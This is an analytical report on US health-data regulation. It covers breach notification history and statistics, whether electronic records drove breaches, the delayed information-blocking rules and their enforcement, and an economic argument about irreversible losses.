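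HHS had planned to publish the final version in May 2026. In its 2026 regulatory agenda, it moved the date to July 2027 and reclassified the project from "final rule stage" to "long term actions", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The firm's lawyers take the new date as a sign that HHS still means to finish at least part of the rule, but they expect it to keep only some of the proposals, probably the less controversial ones that reduce risk the most. They caution that such dates are aspirational. If HHS publishes in July 2027 and keeps its proposed timetable, hospitals will have to comply from about March 2028, when the 2003 encryption provisions will have been in place for 25 years.

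## What did breach notification reveal, and did it reduce breaches?

Hospitals had to follow the Security Rule from 2005, but no federal rule required them to tell patients about data breaches until September 2009, about seven months after Congress ordered HHS to write one. The breach notification rule created the first national record of lost and stolen health data, and it probably gave hospitals a reason to encrypt their laptops. Hacking still grew greatly, and there is little sign that the rule slowed it.

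### State laws and large thefts

California passed the first state breach law in 2002, and it took effect in July 2003. By the summer of 2009, about 45 states had breach laws, according to HHS's *Breach Notification for Unsecured Protected Health Information* (2009), but these laws generally covered financial data rather than medical records. Mississippi passed its law in 2010, and Alabama and South Dakota were the last states to do so, in 2018, according to *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (2023).

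Meanwhile, large amounts of health data were being lost or stolen. In May 2006 burglars took a laptop and an external drive from the home of an analyst at the Department of Veterans Affairs. The devices held the names, birth dates and Social Security numbers of about 26.5 million veterans, and the department took nearly three weeks to announce the theft. In 2007 a state mental health agency reported losing records on 2.9 million people. In 2008 thieves stole a university hospital system's backup tapes, which held 2.2 million records, on the way to storage.

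The federal rule was reactive, coming three years after the theft of the veterans' laptop and six years after California's law took effect. But it was early relative to the spread of EHRs, since only 16% of hospitals had a basic system in 2010.

### Why it took only six months

The HITECH Act became law on 17 February 2009 and gave HHS 180 days to write the breach rule. HHS published it on 24 August, eight days late. The rule applied to breaches from 23 September, although HHS said it would not penalise anyone over breaches discovered before 22 February 2010.

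Congress wrote much of the breach notification rule itself, which explains the rule's speed better than the deadline does, since HHS had missed its deadline for the Security Rule by five years. Section 13402 of the act sets the time limit, the size thresholds, the contents of the letter to patients and the class of mail. HHS acknowledged that the statute "leaves little discretion". Congress also ordered an interim final rule, which let HHS skip the proposal stage.

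Congress gave HHS 60 days to specify which technologies made data secure enough to need no notification. To keep HHS from holding up the rule by failing to decide, Congress provided that an industry standard would apply if the agency missed the deadline. HHS issued the guidance on day 59.

The duty was also modest. HHS estimated that it would cost about $17 million a year, compared with $9 billion for the first year of its 2025 security proposal, and expected most organisations to have procedures already because of state law. Congress could hardly have written the Security Rule in the same way, because it is much easier to set a deadline for mailing a letter than to specify how a hospital should protect its network.

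### What happens after a breach

Suppose a hospital discovers on 1 March that someone has stolen an unencrypted laptop with files on 3,000 patients. It must write to all of them without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of the discovery, which means by 30 April. The letter must describe what happened, the kinds of data on the laptop, how patients can protect themselves and what the hospital is doing about the breach. If more than 500 of the patients live in one state, the hospital must also tell the news media there.

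How soon a hospital must notify HHS of a breach depends on how many people it affects. For 500 people or more, the statute requires notice to HHS "immediately", which the department interpreted to mean when patients are notified, according to Bricker's *HIPAA Regulations*. HHS then posts the breach on a public web page. Privacy advocates had asked Congress for a public list, one of them recalls in *Congress heard us*. For a smaller breach, the hospital sends patients the same letters but can keep a log and submit it to HHS within 60 days of the end of the year.

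A hospital's 60 days to notify patients start when anyone on its staff knows of the breach or should have known. A business associate has 60 days to tell the hospital, and if the associate is an independent contractor, the hospital's 60 days start only when the contractor tells it. Patients could therefore wait 120 days after the contractor finds the breach without anyone breaking the rule.

A hospital that loses a laptop containing patient data does not have to notify anyone if the data were encrypted to the standard in the HHS guidance and the key was kept elsewhere. Firewalls and access controls don't qualify for this exemption, because the data are readable to anyone who gets past them. The Security Rule allowed hospitals to decide against encryption if they had good reasons, but the breach rule then required them to report breaches of the unencrypted data.

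### Who decides what counts as a breach

The statute defined a breach as unauthorised access or disclosure that "compromises the security or privacy" of the information, but it did not define "compromises". In 2009 HHS interpreted the word to mean posing a significant risk of financial, reputational or other harm to the patient. Under this test, a general hospital that disclosed only a patient's name and the fact of a visit might not have to notify anyone, but a drug treatment centre that disclosed the same information probably would.

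This test was weak because the organisation that had lost the data also judged whether the loss was harmful. According to Bloomberg BNA, some members of Congress told HHS that they had never intended such a test. HHS withdrew its draft of the final rule from White House review in 2010 and did not publish the final version until 25 January 2013.

About 70 commenters on the 2009 rule addressed the harm test. By HHS's count, some 60 supported it, including hospitals, insurers and some members of Congress, and about 10 opposed it, mostly consumer groups and other members of Congress. Supporters argued that patients who received letters about trivial incidents would become anxious and then stop reading them. HHS sided with the opponents. It believed that many organisations had set a higher threshold for notification than it intended, according to Inside Privacy's *HITECH Update 3 HHS Revises Breach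 Notification Rule*, and it considered the test too subjective, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Regulations and Eliminates Risk of Harm Standard*.

Since September 2013, organisations have had to treat any disclosure that violates the Privacy Rule as a breach, with a few narrow exceptions, unless they can show a low probability that the data were compromised. They must consider at least four factors: how sensitive and identifiable the data are, who received them, whether anyone actually acquired or viewed them, and how far the organisation has since reduced the risk. If a clinic faxes a test result to the wrong doctor, who confirms shredding it, the clinic can probably document a low probability and would not have to notify the patient. A hospital whose clerk looked up a neighbour's prescriptions would struggle to show a low probability, because the clerk viewed the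 data.

The interim rule saved years at the start, but for about four years organisations worked under a test that HHS later considered flawed. Enforcement was even slower. The first settlement over late notification came in 2017, when Presence Health, an Illinois hospital group, paid $475,000. It had notified patients 44 days late, according to Carter Ledyard.

### From stolen laptops to hacked servers

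*Ransomware Attacks and Data Breaches in US Health Care Systems* (Jiang, Ross and Bai, 2025) covers every breach of 500 or more records reported from October 2009 to October 2024. The table shows its figures for every other year beside ONC's data on hospital EHRs.

| Year of report | Large breaches | From hacking | From all other causes | Records (millions) | Hospitals with an EHR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
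| 2010 | 216 | 8 | 208 | 6.1 | 16% |
| 2012 | 218 | 17 | 201 | 2.9 | 44% |
| 2014 | 314 | 39 | 275 | 19.1 | 76% |
| 2016 | 328 | 114 | 214 | 16.7 | 88% |
| 2018 | 369 | 165 | 204 | 15.2 | 98% |
| 2020 | 663 | 457 | 206 | 35.3 | 99% |
| 2022 | 720 | 570 | 150 | 57.7 | 99% |
| 2024 (to October) | 566 | 457 | 109 | 170.0 | 99% |

Hacking rose from 4% of large breaches in 2010 to 81% in 2024 and accounts for all of the growth in their number. From 2010 to 2024, large breaches exposed 732 million records, 88% of them through hacking. Ransomware, in which attackers lock an organisation's files and demand payment, rose from no reported cases in 2010 to 222 in 2021.

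Theft, by contrast, declined from 135 large breaches in 2010, 68% of that year's total, to 16 in 2024. The 2010 figures come from Ignatovski (2026), *Business Associates' Involvement in US Health Care Data Breaches*, and the 2024 figure comes from HHS's *Annual Report to Congress on Breaches of Unsecured Protected Health Information*.

The records column varies much more than the number of breaches because a few huge incidents dominate it. In 2015, a year the table leaves out, organisations reported 112 million breached records, 79 million of them from one attack on the insurer Anthem. In Ignatovski's data, the average breach affected about 96,000 people, while the median was 3,790. The number of breaches is therefore a better guide than the number of records to how often security fails, though the records column better shows how many people one failure can affect.

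The public list leaves out small breaches, which are far more common. HHS received 74,299 reports of them for 2024, affecting about 341,000 people. Most were mistakes or snooping, such as test results sent to the wrong patient or employees looking up their relatives. Although Congress had voted 15 years earlier to pay hospitals to switch to electronic records, 60% of these breaches involved paper records.

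### Why the totals disagree

Three totals for 2024 are in circulation, and all of them come from the same federal reports.

| What the total covers | Breaches | People or records (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Reports filed from January to October 2024 | 566 | 170.0 |
| Breaches that happened or ended in 2024 | 663 | 242.9 |
| All reports filed in 2024, with later corrections | 742 | 289.8 |

The first row is from Jiang and colleagues and the second from HHS. In the third row, the number of breaches is from HHS and the number of people from The HIPAA Journal's *Largest Healthcare Data Breaches of 2025*. Much of the difference in the number of people affected comes from one incident, the attack on the claims processor Change Healthcare. Jiang and colleagues used an early figure of 100 million people, which the company later raised to about 192.7 million. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2025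 Data Breach Report* (2026) notes that the final notice came 20 months after the attack.

Counts of people affected are least reliable for recent years, because organisations must report within 60 days even if they don't yet know how many people are involved. Some enter 500 or 501 as a placeholder. The insurer Aflac reported 500 people in August 2025 and has since raised the figure to 13.9 million. Conduent, which runs back-office services for insurers and government agencies, raised its figure from 42,616 to 62.2 million.

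Later updates to OCR's breach list can reverse an apparent trend. In early 2026, Healthcare Innovation's *2025 Healthcare Data Breach Report Highlights Decline and Emerging Trends* reported that the number of breaches fell 4.3% in 2025 and that they affected 61.6 million people. By June 2026, The HIPAA Journal counted 772 breaches for 2025, 4% more than in 2024 and the most on record, affecting 139.7 million people. Part of the backlog came from the federal shutdown in late 2025, when OCR added nothing to the list for 43 days. The 2024 count rose only from 725 to 742 after the year ended, according to Security Magazine (2026).

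The figures for 2026 need the same caution. By 9 June the list had 189 breaches affecting more than 19 million people, and 173 of the breaches were hacking incidents, according to TechTarget (2026). At that pace the year would end with about 430 breaches, far fewer than in 2025. Some of the drop may be real, because breaches across all industries fell by 10% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report* (2026). But more of the drop is probably due to reports and corrections still to come.

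None of these totals counts distinct people. The 732 million records amount to more than two for every US resident, so many patients must appear several times. The number of incidents may also be too high, because when hackers break into a billing company, several of its client hospitals may each file a report. In the all-industry data for 2025, 8,019 filings came from 4,080 separate breaches. The totals also exclude breaches that organisations never detect or choose not to report, and nobody knows how many there are.

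### More attacks or better reporting?

The breach table can't show whether health data became much less safe after hospitals bought EHRs, because it has no data from before they did. *Effects of Internal and External Factors on Hospital Data Breaches* contrasts 707 breaches in 2022 with "just 18" in 2009, but the 2009 figure covers only the last ten weeks of the year, when the list had just opened.

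For earlier years, the best available substitute is a database that HHS used in 2009 to estimate the cost of its rule. A nonprofit group had compiled it, largely from published reports. For 2008, it listed 56 health breaches affecting 500 or more people and another 36 of unknown size. In 2010, with reporting compulsory, organisations reported 216 large breaches. Even if all 36 unknown cases were large, the total more than doubled. It is hard to believe that breaches grew that fast in two years, so most of the increase must have come from more reporting. This suggests that before the rule the public heard about fewer than half of the large breaches, and perhaps only a quarter.

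At the time, HHS had four years of data but declined to project a trend because it could not distinguish an increase in breaches from an increase in reporting.

The same doubt applies to the rise of 96 breaches between 2012 and 2014, 74 of which had causes other than hacking. That is roughly what one would expect if the tougher 2013 test led organisations to report incidents they would not have reported before. It could equally mean that more staff were carrying patient data on laptops as hospitals went electronic.

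Reports of hacking rose from 39 in 2014 to 570 in 2022, while reports of all other breaches fell from 275 to 150. More honest reporting is a poor explanation for the increase in hacking reports, because it should have raised every category. Some of the growth may come from attacks that are easier to detect, since ransomware attackers lock files and ask for money, whereas a hospital may never notice that somebody has copied its data. But an increase this large very probably reflects more attacks.

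### Did electronic records cause the breaches?

Most of the increase in large breaches between 2010 and 2022 came after nearly all hospitals had EHRs, which is hard to explain if installing EHRs directly caused breaches. Between 2010 and 2018, the share of hospitals with an EHR rose from 16% to 98%, and the number of large breaches rose by 153. Over the next four years, adoption barely changed, but the number of large breaches rose by another 351.

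Adoption may still have created the exposure, with criminals taking some years to exploit it. Ransomware gangs had little reason to attack a hospital that could carry on with paper charts, but a strong one once doctors couldn't work without the system. The figures are consistent with this account but don't prove it, because attackers also developed new ways to target organisations of every kind in those years.

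The locations of the breaches give another reason for doubt. Organisations named an electronic medical record as the main location in only 20 of the 663 large breaches of 2024, compared with 418 for network servers and 164 for email. These counts understate the role of electronic medical records somewhat, since the reporting form allows only one location and a server may hold copies of the records. The hackers who took data on 5.6 million Yale New Haven Health patients in 2025 never got into its medical record system.

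Business associates, many of which handle claims and billing, filed 16% of the large breach reports for 2024, but those reports covered 85% of the people affected. Congress wanted claims to become electronic when it passed HIPAA in 1996, and Change Healthcare would have held its data even if hospitals had never bought EHRs.

Electronic storage in general, rather than the EHR in particular, almost certainly made breaches bigger. In 2024, large breaches of paper records affected about 3,400 people each on average, while large breaches of network servers affected about 110,000, even excluding the Change Healthcare breach.

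### Did notification make anyone safer?

The best-known evidence comes from state laws. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used Federal Trade Commission data on identity theft from 2002 to 2009. States adopted their laws in different years, so the researchers could compare states that already had one with states that did not. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average.

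That is a modest effect, and it doesn't transfer easily to hospitals. Identity theft is only one of the harms of a medical breach, and a lower rate of identity theft could mean companies improved their security or only that people who were notified froze their credit in time. The federal rule is much harder to evaluate because it took effect in every state on the same day, which left no comparison group.

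Notification laws had some harm to reduce, because identity theft rose after large breaches. *Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches* (2026) examined 19 breaches of at least 10 million records across all industries. In the periods after a breach when the rise was statistically significant, there were about 175,000 to 190,000 more identity theft victims a month than before. The study found no such rise in a placebo test without a large breach. Some of the increase may come from notification itself, since people who receive a letter check their accounts and find frauds they would otherwise have missed.

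In 2009 HHS expected the rule to work mainly through fear of losing business, citing an estimate that lost customers made up 69% of the cost of a breach. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, tested this idea on the retailer Home Depot, which disclosed in 2014 that criminals had stolen 56 million card numbers. They compared 188 stores that had a Lowe's, Home Depot's main rival, within three miles with 114 that didn't, on the theory that angry customers could switch only if there was a rival nearby. They found no difference in sales or visits over 20 weeks and concluded that disclosure laws may be ineffective.

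The study's conclusion is stronger than its data support. The sales estimate is so imprecise that a 15% fall could have gone undetected, although the estimate for visits is more precise and allows for a fall of only about 5%. The study also covers only one retailer for a few months. Still, patients are probably even less likely to switch than shoppers, since their insurance, their doctor or an ambulance crew often decides which hospital they use.

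Lawsuits are the other source of pressure, and notification makes them possible because patients can't sue over a breach they never hear about. Yale New Haven agreed to an $18 million settlement within seven months of its breach. That is about $3 for each person affected, which may not be enough to change a large hospital's security budget.

The fall in theft is the strongest evidence that breach notification reduced breaches. The rule exempted encrypted data, which gave hospitals a direct reason to encrypt portable devices, and HHS reported in 2009 that many were already securing their data to avoid notification. Reported large thefts then fell from 135 a year to 16. Other changes must have helped, such as cheaper encryption and the move of files from laptops to central servers. The exemption also makes the decline look larger than it was, because thefts of encrypted laptops aren't counted.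 Those thefts matter little to patients, since the thief can't read their files.

Encryption does much less against a hacker who logs in with a stolen password, because the system decrypts data for anyone using a valid staff login. Multi-factor login helps, but the breach rule offers no exemption for using it. OCR investigates every large breach, so notification does lead to regulatory scrutiny, but only after an organisation's protections have failed. HHS reports that in 2024 its investigators often found that organisations had introduced multi-factor login, or something equally strong, only after a breach.

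## Why did the information-blocking rules come after nearly every hospital had electronic records?

The Security Rule and the breach notification rule deal with patient data that gets out. Information blocking is the opposite problem, in which a hospital or software company keeps records from people who have good reason to see them. Hospitals had to follow the information-blocking rules about eight years after half of them had a basic EHR, whereas they had to follow the Security Rule about eight years before that point. Some delay was unavoidable, because officials could hardly see the problem until there were electronic records to exchange. Congress added to the delay by not banning the practice until December 2016. HHS then took more than four years to put the ban into effect and nearly five more to act against anyone.

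### Who gains when records don't move

Suppose an independent heart clinic wants a nearby hospital's test results sent to its own software. The hospital's EHR vendor quotes $20,000 to build the connection, plus a fee for every record. The vendor earns money whether the clinic pays or switches to the vendor's EHR. If the clinic does neither, its doctors wait for faxes and repeat some of the tests. Patients then find it easier to see the hospital's own heart specialists, so the hospital has little reason to dispute the fee.

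Real complaints follow much the same pattern. ONC reported to Congress in April 2015 that most of the complaints it received were about vendors, and that many concerned high fees for connecting systems or for sending each record. Contracts can have the same effect, for instance by limiting which outside products a hospital may connect to its EHR. The law firm Alston & Bird's *Information Blocking Enforcement Enters a New Phase* (2026) lists contract restrictions, excessive fees and deliberate delays among the practices that led Congress to act. In its rule on penalties, *Grants, Contracts, and Other Agreements* (2023), HHS OIG warned that blocking can also be part of a fraud, such as when an organisation shares records only with doctors who send it patients.

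The federal payments for adopting EHRs left these incentives in place. In the programme's first stage, a hospital only had to test once whether its software could exchange key clinical data. It received the same payment whether or not a nearby clinic ever received a record.

The payments may have strengthened the vendors' position, because they encouraged most hospitals to buy record systems within about five years. A hospital that has just trained thousands of staff on one product is unlikely to replace it over a connection fee. To switch, it would also need the old vendor's help to move its records.

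### From a ban to a binding rule

Vendors' contracts also helped hide the problem. ONC told Congress in 2015 that it couldn't measure blocking well, mainly because these contracts stopped customers from discussing prices and restrictions. It had received about 60 complaints in 2014 and thought its existing powers were too weak to deal with many of the practices. Congress passed the Cures Act 20 months later.

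| Date | Step | Time since the Cures Act |
|---|---|---|
| 13 December 2016 | Cures Act bans information blocking | |
| 4 March 2019 | ONC proposes its rules | 2 years 3 months |
| 1 May 2020 | ONC publishes the final rule | 3 years 5 months |
| 5 April 2021 | Rules apply to a core set of data | 4 years 4 months |
| 6 October 2022 | Rules apply to nearly all electronic patient data | 5 years 10 months |
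| 1 September 2023 | OIG can fine vendors and networks | 6 years 9 months |
| July 2024 | CMS can reduce payments to providers | 7 years 7 months |
| 11 February 2026 | ONC announces its first notices to vendors | 9 years 2 months |

The ban in the Cures Act was short and very broad. Congress left HHS to identify, by rulemaking, the reasonable and necessary practices that should remain legal, and it set no deadline. A vendor has to pay engineers to build a connection, so some fee is fair, and a hospital may have good reason to withhold a record that would endanger a patient. The hard part for HHS was deciding where reasonable practice ended across a very wide range of arrangements. Congress had left it much less of that work on breach notification.

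Some of the industry also wanted more time. In January 2020 Epic, the largest American EHR vendor, asked HHS to delay the rules, citing the risk to patients' privacy. *HHS Stands Behind Final Rules on Interoperability of Patient Data* (Inserro, 2020) reports that Alex Azar, the HHS secretary, refused and accused opponents of "scare tactics". Epic's concern was reasonable, since HIPAA usually stops protecting a record once a patient sends it to a phone app. But a delay would not have brought those apps under HIPAA, and a company with Epic's market share also stood to lose a good deal if customers could move their data easily.

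HHS had planned to apply the rules from November 2020 but moved the date to April 2021 because of the Covid-19 pandemic. For the next 18 months the rules covered only a core set of data, such as medications, laboratory results and doctors' notes. Since October 2022 they have covered essentially all the electronic PHI that providers use to make decisions about a patient.

The penalties came later still, and the reason is harder to find. OIG proposed its penalty rule in April 2020 and finished it in June 2023. It received only 49 comments, so answering them can't explain the three-year delay. OIG cannot fine anyone for what they did before 1 September 2023, so a vendor could have charged abusive fees without risking a fine for more than six years after Congress banned the practice.

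### What the rules prohibit

The rules apply to healthcare providers, developers of certified health IT (mostly EHR vendors), and health information exchanges and networks, which pass records between providers. They do not cover vendors without certified products, or insurers unless they also run an exchange or network.

A vendor or network breaks the rules if it engages in a practice that it knew, or should have known, was likely to interfere with the access, exchange or use of electronic records. A provider breaks them only if it knew both that the practice was likely to interfere and that it was unreasonable. Suppose a vendor's software and a clinic's written policy both hold back laboratory results for seven days. Only the clinic can defend itself by saying that nobody there considered the effect. It can also argue that its doctors honestly thought patients should hear bad news in person.

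ONC listed eight exceptions to the information-blocking rules in 2020, and there are now ten. They allow organisations to withhold or delay data to prevent harm, protect privacy or security, or maintain their systems. They also cover requests that an organisation can't feasibly meet, the manner in which it supplies data, reasonable fees and licence terms. The two newest protect certain decisions about reproductive healthcare records and some exchanges through TEFCA, a federal framework that links health data networks. Meeting every condition of an exception protects an organisation, but failing to do so isn't necessarily a violation, because OIG considers all the circumstances.

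The fees exception shows why cases could be difficult. It lets a vendor charge for its work, but ONC advised in December 2025 that demanding a share of the other company's revenue in return for data generally doesn't qualify. A vendor could defend many prices between an engineer's bill and a revenue share as reasonable.

OIG can fine vendors, exchanges and networks up to $1 million per violation. *CMPs for Information Blocking* (eCFR, 2026) defines a violation as a single practice that amounts to information blocking, so the total penalty may depend on whether OIG treats a fee charged to 200 clinics as one practice or 200. OIG must also consider the harm, including how many patients and providers the practice affected and for how long.

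Providers face milder consequences. OIG refers them to CMS, which can reduce a hospital's Medicare payment increase, lower a clinician's score in a Medicare payment scheme, or bar a group of providers from a savings-sharing programme for at least a year. These penalties apply only to providers in those programmes, so a nursing home or laboratory outside them must follow the rules but faces none of these penalties for breaking them. *The Block Stops Here* (2025), by AVIA and Leavitt Partners, blames ambiguous wording in the Cures Act for this gap.

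### Nine years without a public penalty

OIG handles complaints in a fixed order, according to HHS OIG's *Information Blocking* (2026). It first checks each complaint against its priorities, which are harm to patients, serious interference with a provider's care, long duration, financial loss and actual knowledge. If it opens a case, it gathers documents and interviews people, often consulting ONC on what the rules mean. OIG gives the organisation a chance to respond before demanding payment, and the organisation can appeal.

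For years this process produced no public results. AVIA and Leavitt Partners wrote in November 2025 that information blocking remained "largely unchecked" and that limited resources had delayed investigations.

HHS announced a crackdown on information blocking in September 2025. In their *Enforcement Alert* (2025), HHS OIG and ONC promised more resources and "decisive action", warned organisations that "enforcement is active", and invited the public to report cases. But HHS had published nothing about its use of the penalties in the two years since they took effect, as the law firm Akerman notes in *HHS Announces Increased Efforts to Curb Information Blocking Practices*.

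On 11 February 2026 ONC announced that it had begun sending notices of nonconformity to some vendors of certified EHRs. The notices concerned possible information blocking and the performance of the interfaces that other programs use to request data. Healthcare Dive (2026) described them as "the first potential enforcement action in nearly a decade". A notice does not impose a fine. The vendor can reply that it is following the rules, and if ONC disagrees, they work out a plan to correct the problem. ONC withdraws the product's certification only if the vendor neglects the plan.

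Thomas Keane, the national coordinator, told a conference in 2026 that fines from OIG "could be quite large" because the law doesn't define what counts as one instance. Withdrawing certification could be more drastic, but much of the cost would fall on the vendor's customers, who need certified software to earn full Medicare payments. A hospital can't replace its EHR in a few months. ONC would therefore find it hard to withdraw certification from a vendor with hundreds of hospitals, and the vendor presumably knows that.

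No one has yet paid a public penalty for information blocking, according to the law firm Parsons Behle & Latimer's *Information Blocking Enforcement Has Arrived*. OIG keeps investigations confidential until it resolves them, so cases may be under way. If ONC's notices count as the first real check, they still came four years and ten months after the rules began to apply. Even under the Security Rule, HHS obtained its first payment sooner.

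### The changes that ONC postponed

ONC has revised these rules far more readily than HHS has revised the Security Rule. It amended them several times from January 2024, and in December 2025 it proposed to tighten them by narrowing some exceptions, including the one on the manner of supplying data, and removing the one for TEFCA. ONC wrote in its summary of the proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, that it was worried organisations were misusing exceptions to avoid sharing data. The proposal would also have removed more than half of the criteria for certified health IT, which HHS expected to save vendors more than 1.4 million hours of work in the first year.

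ONC released the final rule on 26 October 2026. It cuts 14 of the 60 certification criteria and revises seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). It makes none of the proposed changes to information blocking. Landi (2026) reports in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* that ONC scaled back its certification plans.

The EHR Association (2026), the vendors' trade body, objected to the information-blocking changes during the rulemaking and links their postponement to those objections. It thanked ONC for taking the objections seriously and allowing "time for additional consideration", but it may be overstating its influence. Vendors got a good part of the relief ONC had proposed for them, while the stricter limits on their conduct have no date.

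The postponement probably matters less than the lack of penalties. OIG has not publicly tested the existing exceptions against any vendor or hospital, so it is unclear how much protection they give. The 2025 proposal was partly meant to close loopholes that a few decided cases might already have closed or shown to be unimportant.

### How common is information blocking?

ONC has taken complaints through a web portal since the rules began to apply in April 2021. By the end of March 2026, it had received 1,792 claims of possible blocking, 1,096 of them from patients, according to ONC's *Information Blocking Claims* (2026). Of the total, 293 claims (16%) were against certified vendors and 1,407 (79%) were against providers, the group whose knowledge is hardest to prove and whose penalties are mildest.

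A recorded claim is only an allegation, which OIG may not have investigated. Many patients who complain have probably had trouble getting their own records from a clinic, which may have been slow or disorganized rather than blocking information.

The rate of complaints is also a poor measure of the rate of blocking. ONC had received 856 complaints by November 2023, according to its *Perspectives on Information Blocking* (2024), and 1,336 by August 2025, according to ASTP/ONC (2025), the office's new name. It received about 27 a month up to November 2023, 23 a month over the next 21 months, and 65 a month over the seven months after that. The increase probably came from more people hearing of the portal, since blocking is very unlikely to have almost tripled just as HHS announced its crackdown and asked people to report cases.

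Surveys are better evidence because they cover the same kinds of organisation each time. The American Hospital Association asked hospitals whether they had seen possible blocking by others, and ONC's *Trends in Hospital Leaders' Perceptions of Information Blocking* (2026) reports the answers.

| Hospitals reporting possible blocking by | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any organisation | 42% | 32% | 27% | 19% |
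| Other healthcare providers | 36% | 12% | 9% | 13% |
| State, regional and local exchanges | 19% | 20% | 15% | 8% |
| EHR vendors | 17% | 22% | 12% | 9% |
| National networks | 7% | 6% | 4% | 3% |

The share in the top row fell by more than half in four years. The steepest fall, from 36% to 12% for other providers, is the least reliable. In 2022, 12% of hospitals reported blocking by other providers, but 29% said that providers often or sometimes favoured their own referral partners when exchanging data, a practice ONC counts as possible blocking. Either many hospitals didn't regard that practice as blocking, or the two questions measured different things.

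Health information exchanges see information blocking more closely because their business is moving records. A study in a medical informatics journal surveyed 89 of them before the rules applied, and 55% reported that EHR vendors blocked information at least some of the time, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Most EHR vendors still applying information blocking practices, study finds*. The most common complaint, from 42%, was unreasonably high prices.

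The share of health information exchanges reporting at least one instance of possible blocking by anyone fell from more than 90% in 2019 to 71% in 2025, according to ONC's comparison of their answers, described by Olsen (2026) in *Fewer health information exchanges say they experience info blocking*. Olsen adds that, in ONC's view, some organisations may still be blocking information often. In the latest survey, 76 of 87 exchanges replied, according to ONC's *Progress on Interoperability and Ongoing Improvements* (2026), so 71% is about 54 organisations. The response rate was high, but the group is so small that a handful of different answers would move the result by several points.

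Exchanges report far more blocking than hospitals do, partly because each exchange deals with dozens of hospitals and vendors and needs only one bad experience to report it. According to TechTarget, exchanges may also see EHR vendors as competitors, which would make them quicker to blame vendors. Patients mostly deal with their own doctors and hospitals, so they complain about providers. None of these groups can see another organisation's motives, and under the rules, whether a refusal was illegal often depends on the motive.

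Only 50% to 60% of hospitals reply to the survey, and ONC leaves out those that answer "don't know", which further weakens the results. Hospitals with few technical staff are probably more likely to be missing and more likely to have trouble getting data. In the 2021 answers, hospitals whose vendors had a small share of the national market reported blocking more often, according to an ONC blog post.

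### Is the decline due to the rules?

As with breach notification, the rules took effect for everyone on the same day, so researchers have no comparison group. The hospital survey has no figure from before the rules, because hospitals answered its first round between April and June 2021, when the rules had just begun to apply. The exchange survey has a figure from 2019, but its next round was in 2023, so researchers can't tell from it whether the fall began before or after April 2021.

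There were also other reasons for blocking to decline. ONC's 2020 rule required certified EHRs to include standard interfaces for requesting data, which makes connections cheaper to build and harder to refuse on technical grounds. The ban was in the same document, but the interface requirement would have had much the same effect without it. TEFCA had also carried nearly 500 million records by February 2026. People's idea of blocking may have changed too. In 2019 an annoyed exchange manager could call almost any delay blocking, but by 2025 the same manager might have known which delays the rule's exceptions allowed.

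Fear of fines is a poor explanation for the decline in the hospital survey, because OIG had fined nobody at the time. But a rule can change behaviour before anyone enforces it. Hospital lawyers read new regulations, and many organisations will drop a practice once it is clearly illegal, even if punishment is unlikely.

Comparing different kinds of blocking gives the best evidence that the rules had an effect. Between 2021 and 2025, the share of hospitals reporting that other providers refused outright to exchange data fell from 26% to 6%. High prices were the most common complaint about vendors in every survey, and the share of hospitals reporting them did not change significantly from 2023 to 2025. An outright refusal is easy to recognise as illegal, so compliance staff can stop it without waiting for a test case. A vendor can defend a high price under the fees exception, and it has little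 reason to lower the price until OIG shows where the limit is.

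## What did the lag cost, and which costs could be recovered?

Late rules on health records allowed both recoverable and permanent losses. If an EHR vendor charged a clinic an unfair connection fee in 2015, a court or an agency could in principle have made the vendor repay it, but little of the recoverable money has been returned. The privacy a patient lost when a hacker copied their psychiatric notes that year cannot be restored. The delay in making rules explains only some of these permanent losses.

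### Three tests for a loss

A cost is recoverable if money, repair or a later rule can make up for it. The table shows whether money can make up for each loss, whether a later rule can reverse it, and whether anyone has done either. If nobody repairs a loss, it is permanent for the person who bore it, even if it could have been repaired.

| Loss | Can money make it good? | Can a later rule reverse it? | Has anyone made it good? |
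|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed medical records | Only the fraud that follows | No | A few dollars a person, and credit monitoring |
| Deaths during ransomware attacks | No | No | No |
| Delayed care | Only if the delay did no lasting harm | No | Partly, because nearby hospitals took most of the patients |
| Revenue a hospital lost in an attack | Yes | No | Apparently not |
| Payments providers missed while Change Healthcare was down | Yes | No | Mostly, through loans and late claims |
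| Adding security and data exchange to installed systems | Yes | No, though it can make the work cheaper | Mostly not |
| Dependence on one EHR vendor | Yes, at the price of switching | Partly, by requiring standard interfaces | Partly, but no vendor has paid a public penalty |

A patient can't replace a stolen diagnosis or date of birth the way a bank replaces a stolen card number. A stricter rule therefore protects only the records that thieves haven't copied yet.

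### Acting before the facts are in

Waiting is worth more when acting now could cause a permanent loss. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, worked this out for wild land that somebody wants to develop before anyone knows how much people will value it. A developer can still build later if the land turns out to matter little, but nobody can restore it if it is developed now and turns out to matter a great deal. Leaving the land alone lets the owner act on whatever people learn in the meantime. Economists call the extra value of waiting quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

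For wild land, keeping the choice open means waiting. For patient records it means acting, because the event nobody can undo is the leak. (People make the same argument about irreversible harm from AI.)

Suppose a state must decide whether hospitals should encrypt a shared register of patients. Encryption costs $3 million for the first five years and $3 million for the next five. If the hospitals leave the register unencrypted, thieves will copy it within five years. There is a one in four chance that criminals will find a use for the data, in which case the theft does $20 million of harm. Otherwise it does none. By year five everyone will know which is the case.

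Leaving the register unencrypted has a one-in-four chance of costing $20 million, or $5 million on average. Ten years of encryption costs $6 million, so an official who ignores the chance to learn decides against it. But the state can require encryption for five years and then look again. It has a three-in-four chance of dropping the requirement then, at a cost to the hospitals of $3 million, and a one-in-four chance of keeping it, at a total cost of $6 million. The average is $3.75 million, which is less than $5 million, so the state should act now even though the rule will probably turn out to have been unnecessary.

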